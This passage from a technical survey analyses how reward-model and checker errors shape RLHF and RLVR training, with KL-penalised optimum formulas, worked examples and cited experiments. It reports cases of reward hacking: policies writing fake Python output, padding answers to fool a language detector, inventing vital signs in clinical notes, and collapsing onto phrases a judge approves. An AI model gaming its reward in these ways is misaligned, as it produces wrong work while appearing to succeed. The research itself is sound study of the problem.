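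A KL penalty does not remove the problem. For RLHF with such a penalty, the theorem requires only that every prompt has a response with low true reward and a sufficiently small reference probability. The penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving a response of reference probability 10⁻⁶ is 0.1 × ln 10⁶, or about 1.4 points of reward. At 10⁻¹², it is 2.8 points, so making the response a million times rarer in the training data only doubles the score needed to justify it.

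These worst-case results prove that some harmful reward model fits the data, but not that ordinary training would find it. They also assume that the policy fully optimises the proxy. Shang and colleagues show that this can take policy gradient a long time when the overrated responses are rare. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they leave open how much of the error seen in practice comes from this mechanism.

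### Why more labels of the same kind are not enough

The harmful reward models in these theorems can exist because the data constrain rare responses only weakly. Ackermann and colleagues describe another failure that remains even with unlimited data, because the network generally cannot represent human preferences exactly.

The best parameters then depend on the responses used to test them. With unlimited comparisons of reference responses, training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on those responses. After the first update, however, the policy gradient requires the parameters with the lowest loss on the current policy's responses, which are generally different. More labels from the reference policy only bring the estimate closer to the wrong parameters. The estimate is therefore statistically inconsistent, and so in general is the policy gradient computed from it.

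Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how reward error can grow outside the training data. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its true reward be 2x − x², which peaks at 100 words. If the reference answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, the least-squares line is x + 1/6. Its root-mean-square error over that range is only 0.07. But the line keeps rising, and at 200 words it predicts a reward of 2.17 when the true reward is 0. A line fitted to answers between 100 and 200 words would slope downwards.

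Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift without new labels by refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on those the current policy is more likely to produce. Each comparison's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios π/π_ref for its two responses. With exact weights and unlimited data, this recovers the best parameters for the current policy. With finite data, the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the three-response problem, a policy split evenly between B and C would give a comparison between them a weight of about 2,500, so a few labels would dominate the fit.

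Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be impractical, so the method alternates between refitting it and training the policy on 100,000 samples. At each refit, the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, where the new reward model should be most accurate.

The first test used a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of four hidden units. The original reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. With refitting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

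In the language-model experiments, a gold reward model labelled the comparisons and evaluated the results. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the dataset's summaries 62.9% of the time when trained with PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 80.5% and 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three points for each model.

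These gains are weak evidence for the correction itself. Raw importance weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the main language-model experiments, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also tested a variant that moved the KL reference point but kept the original reward model. In that single-seed comparison, plain PPO won 59.6% of the time, the variant 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without correcting the reward. Moving the reference point loosens the KL penalty, but weakening the penalty in plain PPO did not match the full method.

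Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled responses from the current policy instead of weights. They train the reward model so that its internal representations of old and new responses look alike. Their error bound depends on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can stay finite when the distributions do not overlap, but the bound assumes that the scores vary smoothly. They tested the method on prompts that a chatbot should either answer or refuse. Adapting the reward model after each pass of PPO made the true reward rise faster and improved results on a separate evaluation set.

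### Measurements during training

The most direct test is to compare the reward model with the true reward on the policy's own responses as training proceeds. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) did this on tasks with a known scoring rule, such as using as many words from a fixed list as possible or working through an arithmetic expression. They fitted a reward model to 50,000 comparisons and froze it. During training, the reward model picked the better of two new responses from the policy, and the policy learned from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs rather than scores.

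On most tasks, the frozen reward model's agreement with the true reward declined as the policy trained, at some points falling to about 50%, which is no better than chance. A reward model that received new labels during training kept its accuracy and sometimes improved, despite seeing far fewer labels in total. Updating helped less in a more realistic chat setting, where a stronger reward model served as the true reward.

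Pairwise accuracy can also fall even if reward error doesn't grow. As a policy settles on one kind of response, the two responses in a pair become more alike and harder to rank. This still harms training, because errors then make up a larger share of the differences in score. But the updated reward models stayed accurate while their policies also improved, which suggests that harder pairs don't fully explain the frozen models' decline.

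Results on fixed test sets also suggest that drift in the policy's responses is the main concern. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses both reduced a reward model's accuracy, and that unfamiliar responses reduced it more. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that an automatic checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. They add that nobody has directly measured how often a drifting policy produces exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning.

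The reward does not always become less accurate as the policy trains. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a judge of about 26 billion parameters that never saw the correct answers. They calibrated the judge on other models' answers, froze it, and checked all 25,600 training responses against the answer key. The judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 95.6% of the time. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 updates, so the average error did not grow. The policy's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key was used as the reward.

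This was a favourable case, with a short run on one random seed, a judge much larger than the policy, and a task with definite answers. The researchers also work for the company that built the judge. In a second run, on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge was overconfident because these problems were harder than those used to calibrate it. Even so, the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout the 50 updates, so the policy did not learn to exploit the error in that time.

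## Which policy does training settle on under a KL penalty?

With a frozen reward model, training can settle only at a stationary point of the proxy objective, which is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. If the policy could be any probability distribution over responses, this objective would have exactly one maximum. A short formula gives the policy at that maximum, including the probability it assigns to an overrated response.

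### The optimum over all distributions

Take a single prompt. The tilted policy reweights the reference policy by an exponential function of the proxy reward:

π_s(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s · r̂(y)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and s measures the strength of optimisation. Set s = 1/β, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r̂(y) = β · log(π_s(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

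Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_s)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π_s, so the tilted policy with s = 1/β is the unique optimum. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give this proof for a finite set of responses. (With infinitely many responses and heavy-tailed scores, Z can be infinite, and then there is no optimum.)

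Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Policy gradient also stops at the tilted policy if the policy has one logit per response. The logits change as they do without a penalty, except that g(y) = r̂(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) replaces the proxy reward. Finite logits all stop changing only if g is the same for every response, which is the condition that defines the tilted policy. The formula for the tilted policy doesn't give the time training takes to reach it.

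### The three-response problem, solved

In the business-plan example, the tilted policy gives the ordinary response A a weight of 0.9, the good response B a weight of 0.099 · exp(1/β), and the exploitative response C a weight of 0.001 · exp(2/β). Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities.

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
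| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.307 | 0.589 | 0.104 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 2.67 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Proxy reward increases with every row of the table, while true reward peaks near β = 0.35. Below about β = 0.23, training leaves the policy worse than it started. Every row describes a fully converged run, so better optimisation would not help.

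The good response, B, starts out 99 times as likely as the exploitative response, C, but C scores one point higher. The two become equally likely when exp(1/β) = 99, at β = 0.22, and C is more likely at any smaller β. If C had started out a thousand times less likely, the crossover would have come at β = 0.09.

Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the same kind of optimum for a real language model. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so they could read both probabilities off the model and apply the formula directly. The proxy was a judge they had prompted to reward agreement with the user. The model alone chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards the judge's scores at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. Because the researchers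 built the error into the judge deliberately, the experiment shows how far an error can move the optimum but doesn't measure how common such errors are.

### Where true reward peaks

The location of the peak follows from differentiating the tilted policy. As s increases, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate r̂(y) − E[r̂]. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

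dE[r*]/ds = E[r* · (r̂ − E[r̂])] = Cov(r*, r̂)

where the averages use the current tilted policy. True reward rises while the covariance is positive and falls while it is negative, so any peak lies where the covariance reaches zero. For a small tilt, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also derives, the gain in true reward is roughly s times the covariance under the reference policy.

In the three-response problem, the correlation between true and proxy reward is 0.95 at the start, reaches zero at β ≈ 0.35 and is −0.91 at β = 0.2. The correlation changes even though the responses' scores don't, because most of the variation in score is at first between A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly, and later between B and C, which it ranks the wrong way round. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same reversal in a traffic simulation, where the proxy rewards stopping indefinitely on a motorway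 on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the problem doesn't show up in their driving, but a policy optimised for the proxy does stop there indefinitely.

Since r* = r̂ − e, the covariance between r* and r̂ is zero when Cov(e, r̂) equals Var(r̂). At the peak, then, an extra point of proxy reward comes with an extra point of error, on average, among the policy's responses. The proxy reward can still be informative when errors are large, as long as the error grows more slowly than the proxy reward.

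With many prompts, the relevant quantity is the covariance between the reward model's scores and true reward within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model that correctly scores easy prompts above hard ones can correlate strongly with true reward overall and still rank the responses to each prompt wrongly. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so correlation that comes from differences between prompts does not help.

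*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-covariance condition to choose the strength of a related method, which samples several responses and picks among them with odds that rise exponentially with their score. As the strength increases, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Choosing the strength this way requires true scores for a sample of responses.

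They also state that the curve can turn at most once, but this is guaranteed only if average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. A counterexample adds a fourth response to the business-plan prompt, with true reward 1, proxy reward 3 and a reference probability of one in a billion. True reward then peaks near β = 0.35 as before, falls to about −0.95 at β = 0.1, and climbs back to almost 1 at β = 0.05. A fall in true reward therefore doesn't prove that stronger optimisation would reduce it further.

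The covariance rule compares finished runs at different values of β. Within a single run, the policy passes through the tilted policies in order only if training moves each log-probability in proportion to the response's score advantage. Ordinary policy gradient moves the log-probabilities of common responses faster than those of rare ones, so it takes a different path even when it ends at the same policy.

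### What the error costs

The identity that gave the optimum also measures the damage. Replace the proxy reward in it by the true reward, and let π* be the policy that maximises the true regularised objective E[r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Any other policy π falls short of π* on that objective by exactly

β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training on the proxy leads to the tilted policy, so the reward error lowers the KL-penalized true reward by β times the KL divergence from the proxy optimum to the true optimum. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the version for sequential decisions, such as choosing tokens one at a time, and credits it to work from 2017 and 2020.

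If the proxy reward never differs from the true reward by more than ε, the proxy optimum scores at most 2ε below π* on the true objective. Switching between the two rewards changes any policy's objective by at most ε. The proxy optimum scores at least as high as π* on the proxy objective, so after a change of at most ε to each policy's score, it can be at most 2ε behind. This bound holds for every β.

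Small errors cost much less. Dandapanthula and colleagues follow a path of policies from the proxy optimum to the true one by removing a fraction t of the error at a time, and obtain the exact cost

(1/β) · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_t(e) dt

where Var_t(e) is the variance of the error under the policy at point t. If the errors are small relative to β, the variance hardly changes along the path and the cost is about Var(e)/(2β). Halving every error then cuts the cost to a quarter. An error of size at most ε has a variance of at most ε², so the cost is also at most ε²/(2β), which is tighter than 2ε when ε is below 4β.

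In the earlier example, two equally good responses each have reference probability 0.5, and one gets a bonus of 0.2 for flattery. At β = 1 the policy gives the flattering response 55% of the time, and the exact loss from the reward error and its approximation are both 0.005. The approximation is far off in the three-response problem at β = 0.1. The error variance under the reference policy is 0.009, which gives an approximate loss of 0.045, but the actual loss is 2.45 because the policies on the path give C far more probability than the reference does.

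These losses in regularised value include the KL penalty, so they can differ a lot from the loss of true reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that a method can do well on the regularised objective without doing well on plain reward. At β = 1, the proxy optimum in the three-response problem is within 0.013 of the best regularised value, but its true reward is only 0.22 out of a possible 1, because such a strong penalty keeps even the ideal policy near the reference. In the flattery example, no true reward is lost, and the whole loss comes from the KL penalty on a change that doesn't improve true reward.

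Developers can also use the integral to choose which responses to label before training. It depends on the error under the policies between the two optima, so labels on typical reference responses can miss most of the relevant error. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead use what they call envelope sampling, which draws responses in proportion to the highest probability that any policy optimised for a reward close to the judge's would give them. In the trivia experiment, 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

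A more realistic test used clinical notes. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the untrained model, 19.8% of notes after training contained three or more invented vital signs. When they were envelope notes, the figure was 1.0%, below the untrained model's 1.6%. Another language model supplied the labels in place of physicians. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which developers usually cannot check.

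### Networks with shared parameters

A language model cannot set the probability of each response separately, because all the probabilities depend on the same weights. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that training therefore minimises KL(π ‖ π_s) over the policies the network can represent. If the network cannot represent the tilted policy, this divergence may have several local minima.

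For example, suppose the tilted policy has two peaks, with 90% of its probability on short answers and 10% on long ones, but the network can only produce a single peak, which training can shift. A policy that matches the short peak has a divergence of about ln(1/0.9) = 0.1, and one that matches the long peak has about ln(1/0.1) = 2.3. Both are local minima if the peaks are far enough apart, so a run that starts near the long peak can stay there. With β = 0.1, its proxy objective is then 0.22 lower than it would be at the short peak. Whether staying at the long peak raises or lowers true reward depends on which peak the proxy overrates.

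The policy that training settles on can also depend on the algorithm. Some methods fit the equation for the tilted policy by least squares instead of following the policy gradient. Zhang shows that both approaches have the same optimum if the network can represent it, but can settle on different policies otherwise.

### The scale of the scores

Multiplying every proxy reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that two reward models can therefore lead to different policies even if they rank every pair of responses identically. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the same for both.

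Developers often standardise scores before training. In the three-response problem, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.305 under the reference policy. Dividing the scores by it makes β = 0.5 act like β = 0.15 on the original scale, so the true reward at the optimum drops from 0.40 to −0.75. A β that worked with one reward model is therefore no guide to the right value for another unless their scores have comparable scales.

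### Preference collapse with a correct reward

The tilted policy keeps part of the reference policy's preferences. If two responses have equal rewards, their probability ratio is the same as under the reference policy at every β (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*). A response that was rare for an irrelevant reason, such as unusual wording, therefore stays less likely than a common response with the same reward.

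*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty distorts the policy's preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the reward model reflects this exactly. If the reference policy suggests tea 10% of the time and coffee otherwise, the optimal policy suggests tea 14% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.1 and 99.7% at β = 0.05. Some β between 0.1 and 1 gives 60%, but the right value depends on the reference policy's preference, which differs from prompt to prompt. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority preference virtually disappears, preference collapse.

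The extreme case seems to be common. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. The reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The reference model's imbalance is probably due to differences in length, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. Neither early stopping nor replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family removes the distortion, because the objective has the wrong optimum.

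Xiao and colleagues' remedy rewards the policy for spreading its probability across responses, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r̂), with no reference term. Applied without restriction, it made the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model produce mostly meaningless text. Applied only to responses that were plausible under the reference model, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT.

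Whether preference collapse is an error depends on the designers' goal. If they want the highest average true reward, always suggesting the majority's drink is correct. If they want answers to reflect how opinion is divided, it is a failure that no improvement to the reward model will fix.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often find a bias in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and subtract it. This changes the optimal policy, which can shift towards a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

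Removing one bias from the reward can make another worse. In a simple model, length and expressed confidence are measured in standard deviations and are jointly normal under the reference policy, with a correlation of −0.6 because longer answers contain more caveats. The proxy reward is quality plus 0.5 times length plus 0.5 times confidence, and quality is independent of both. Tilting moves the average of each feature by s times its covariance with the proxy. At s = 1, confidence rises by only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, because the bonus for length also favours caveats. Without the length term, answers are 0.3 shorter than under the reference policy and confidence rises by 0.5, because the length bonus no longer offsets part of the confidence bonus.

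Lamparth and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The results below are averaged over four random seeds.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
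| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. But shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, so part of the drop in trivia accuracy may come directly from the penalty rather than from the reward model scoring confident answers higher.

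Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably catch the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or overcorrect, depending only on the reference policy, while every score on the fixed set stays the same. This holds even if the testers know the true reward. To distinguish these outcomes, testers need to optimise a policy against the reward before and after the correction, then measure true reward and the other suspected biases on the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of this.

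They also retested one correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length across a benchmark from 0.32 to 0.04. After the correction, four of the five reward models scored shorter answers higher within individual prompts, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. The benchmark-wide figure was misleading because the optimum depends on reward differences within each prompt.

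### When the reward model changes too

All of this assumes a frozen reward model. If developers refit it to the current policy's responses, the proxy objective changes each time the policy does. A fixed point is then a reward model that best fits the policy's responses, paired with a policy that is optimal for that reward model. Such a pair may not exist, and training may not find it even if it does. Ackermann and colleagues, whose method alternates between refitting the reward model and updating the policy, say that correcting the reward model in this way does not guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

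The earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve can show the difficulty. An answer of x hundred words has true reward 2x − x², and the reward model can only learn a straight line. Suppose that answer lengths under the reference policy are normally distributed, with an average of 50 words and a standard deviation of 30. If the current average is m hundred words, the best-fitting line has slope 2 − 2m. Optimising fully for that line under the KL penalty gives a new average of

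0.5 + (0.09/β) · (2 − 2m)

At β = 0.18, the first round raises the average length from 50 to 100 words. The line refitted at 100 words is flat, so length no longer affects the reward in the second round, and the penalty returns the policy to 50 words. This cycle repeats forever, so no single objective can be increasing at every step. The swings die out at a higher β and grow at a lower one.

There is a fixed point at 75 words, the average length under the true optimum. If each round stopped halfway to its new optimum, the policy would reach 75 words in the first round and stay there. So, at least in this example, refitting often with small policy changes in between is safer than optimising fully after each refit.

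Moving the KL penalty's reference point also changes which policy training settles on. In Zhang's method, the penalty keeps the policy close to the recent version of itself that generated the training data. If the reward model stays frozen and each round optimises fully, then after n rounds the policy is the original reference policy tilted with s = n/β. In the three-response problem with β = 1, three rounds give a true reward of 0.48, five give −0.19 and ten give −0.99. The penalty now limits each step but not the total distance from the original reference, so moving the reference is safe only if refitting the reward model removes the errors that the policy would otherwise exploit.

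Feedback that depends on the policy can also make a small initial preference permanent. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the model's training. In their simulation, 50 of the 100 possible actions were correct, and these were divided into two separate groups. GRPO with a fixed reward and any positive KL penalty kept both groups. Self-distillation collapsed to whichever group the starting policy slightly favoured, because that group supplied more of the correct examples, and these made similar actions more likely in the next round. Raising β did not prevent the collapse.

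## Do experiments confirm that systematic error is worse than random error?

To test whether errors that the policy can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones, researchers need the true reward, which RLHF lacks. They therefore often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer 1 or 0, for instance by comparing it with the known result of a calculation. They can corrupt an exact checker's marks in a chosen way, train a model on them, and still measure the model's true accuracy at every update.

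### How much signal random errors leave

Random errors multiply the reward gradient by the gap between the average scores of correct answers (1 − ρ⁻) and wrong ones (ρ⁺), where ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ are again the rates of false rejections and false acceptances:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

An exact checker has J = 1, one that guesses has J = 0, and one that favours wrong answers has a negative J.

Rad and colleagues work out the consequences for GRPO, which divides the scores by their standard deviation σ within each group of answers to the same problem. This turns the gap into J/σ. If a single logit controls the share p of wrong answers, then

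dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the policy gradient and the other from converting the logit into a probability. Only J can change the sign, so the share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J is positive, rises toward one if J is negative, and stays the same if J is zero. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

That estimate leaves out σ, which also depends on the errors. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, J is 0.7. Learning then runs at 70% of the speed it would have with an exact checker when half the answers are correct, but at 47% when 90% are correct and at 17% when 99% are. With an exact checker, σ shrinks as the answers become uniformly correct, so dividing by it magnifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes, whereas random rejections keep σ large. Late in training, the share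 of wrong answers falls as 1/t² with an exact checker but only as 1/t with random rejections. Cutting that share to a tenth multiplies the training time by about three with an exact checker and by ten with random rejections, so a run of fixed length with random rejections can end well short of full accuracy.

### Do models tolerate random flips?

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped the test results at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracy at J = 0.3, which was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. The formula can account for the difference between the two kinds of error. If 85% of answers are wrong, the model learns about a third faster with 60% false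 rejections and 10% false acceptances than with the rates swapped, because σ is smaller.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, ran a harsher test by reversing the reward for every answer to a share of the mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J is 0.4 there, which predicts only slower learning.

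These flips depend on the question, so they are not strictly random. J is −1 on a reversed question and 1 on any other, and the model improves only if what it learns from the correctly marked questions outweighs what it learns from the reversed ones. Models may well differ in how much they learn from each group, and the formula has no term for this.

The Qwen result may also look better than it is. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain from random rewards to test problems in the model's pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete the text of more than half of them. Random and incorrect rewards barely helped it on newly generated arithmetic problems.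 Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen model, so memorisation may not explain their result, and researchers still disagree about why random rewards help.

In other experiments, the harm from random errors ranged from negligible to severe. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random flips lowered it by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty. With that penalty, the flips also move the optimum, so longer training would not necessarily recover the lost points.

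### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on one task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates. Each update used 64 new problems with four answers per problem, and an exact checker recorded the true accuracy alongside the corrupted reward. The table gives accuracy on another 500 problems after training.

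| Checker error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that set a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
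| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. OLMo scored 80.0% with random rejections, well below its result with an exact checker. That gap fits the formula's prediction that learning slows near the end, but Qwen showed no such gap.

Systematic false rejections also only delayed learning, even in an extreme case. The checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can avoid a false rejection by changing how it writes a correct answer, but the answer must still be correct to earn the reward.

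Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 updates. Nearly every answer then scored 1, so scores within a group no longer differed and the gradient vanished. In the formula, J had fallen to zero. Accuracy stayed at the level it had reached, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

The two keywords had different effects. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt suffered, but within 16 attempts it solved 90.0% of problems, almost as many as after training with an exact checker (91.0%). Models rewarded for "python" stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote something resembling a Python program and made up its output, so their accuracy collapsed.

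The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other versions of the training algorithm (apart from a slight late decline in one plateau), and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one keyword stalls training and another ruins it

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure whether answers containing the trigger tend to be correct. They standardise each answer's true reward within its group, as GRPO does, and define the trigger's conditional advantage as the average over answers that contain it. For example, if 20% of all answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.4. If 30% of the answers containing the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25.

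They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's answers. These four runs are typical:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
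| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau, whether the phrases were common or rare. Rewarding phrases associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if the phrases were common, but rare ones faded. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

A small example shows why frequency matters. Suppose that 20% of the answers to a problem are correct, 5% are wrong but contain the trigger, and 75% are wrong and don't contain it. The checker gives correct and triggered answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and each kind of answer has one logit. At first, the logit of the correct answers rises four times as fast as that of the triggered answers, because correct answers are four times as common. The triggered answers reach a share of about 7%, then shrink towards zero as correct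 answers take over. If the triggered answers start at 30% instead, they take over and accuracy falls to zero. Rad and colleagues prove a similar winner-takes-all result for competing correct methods of solving a problem.

Full convergence with a very weak KL penalty would give a different result. The tilted policy preserves the ratio between equally scored responses, so accuracy would end near 80% in the first case and 40% in the second. In general, if a checker's only errors are false acceptances, every correct answer has the highest possible score, so the tilted policy is at least as accurate as the reference policy and J can't be negative. So neither the KL optimum nor J predicts the collapse under "python", which has to come from the path that training took among policies with equal proxy reward.

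The example is too favorable to correct answers, though. OLMo initially produced more correct answers than answers containing "reason step by", yet the phrase came to dominate. A network with shared parameters presumably learns the phrase faster because it earns the reward on every problem, whereas each problem has its own solution.

### The initial error rate is a poor guide

The checker that rejected English answers marked almost every correct answer wrong at first, but training recovered. The "python" checker started with a very low false-acceptance rate, but accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version but led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward trained the model to systematically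 overestimate or underestimate.

Small changes to the checker or the starting model could reverse the outcome. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the keyword. Wrong answers with the keyword then scored 0.8 or 0.5 on average, less than correct answers. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so this error did not affect it. However, its accuracy fell when the checker accepted near misses, except at the tightest tolerance, probably because the model could already produce nearly correct answers.

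Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. Checkers that accepted any answer within a certain length range mostly caused a delay, because the models did not learn to produce answers in that range reliably.

Using the exact checker for one update in ten removed most of the damage in the plateau cases. Preventing the collapse required using it for one update in two. In most of these runs, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

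Egashira and colleagues wrote all these errors by hand for a single arithmetic task. A real checker may make several kinds of error at once, and its errors may depend on the problem as well as the answer.

### Errors in real checkers

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi find much the same division among errors that nobody introduced deliberately. The clearest collapses occurred when AI judges approved certain empty phrases. In one study, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

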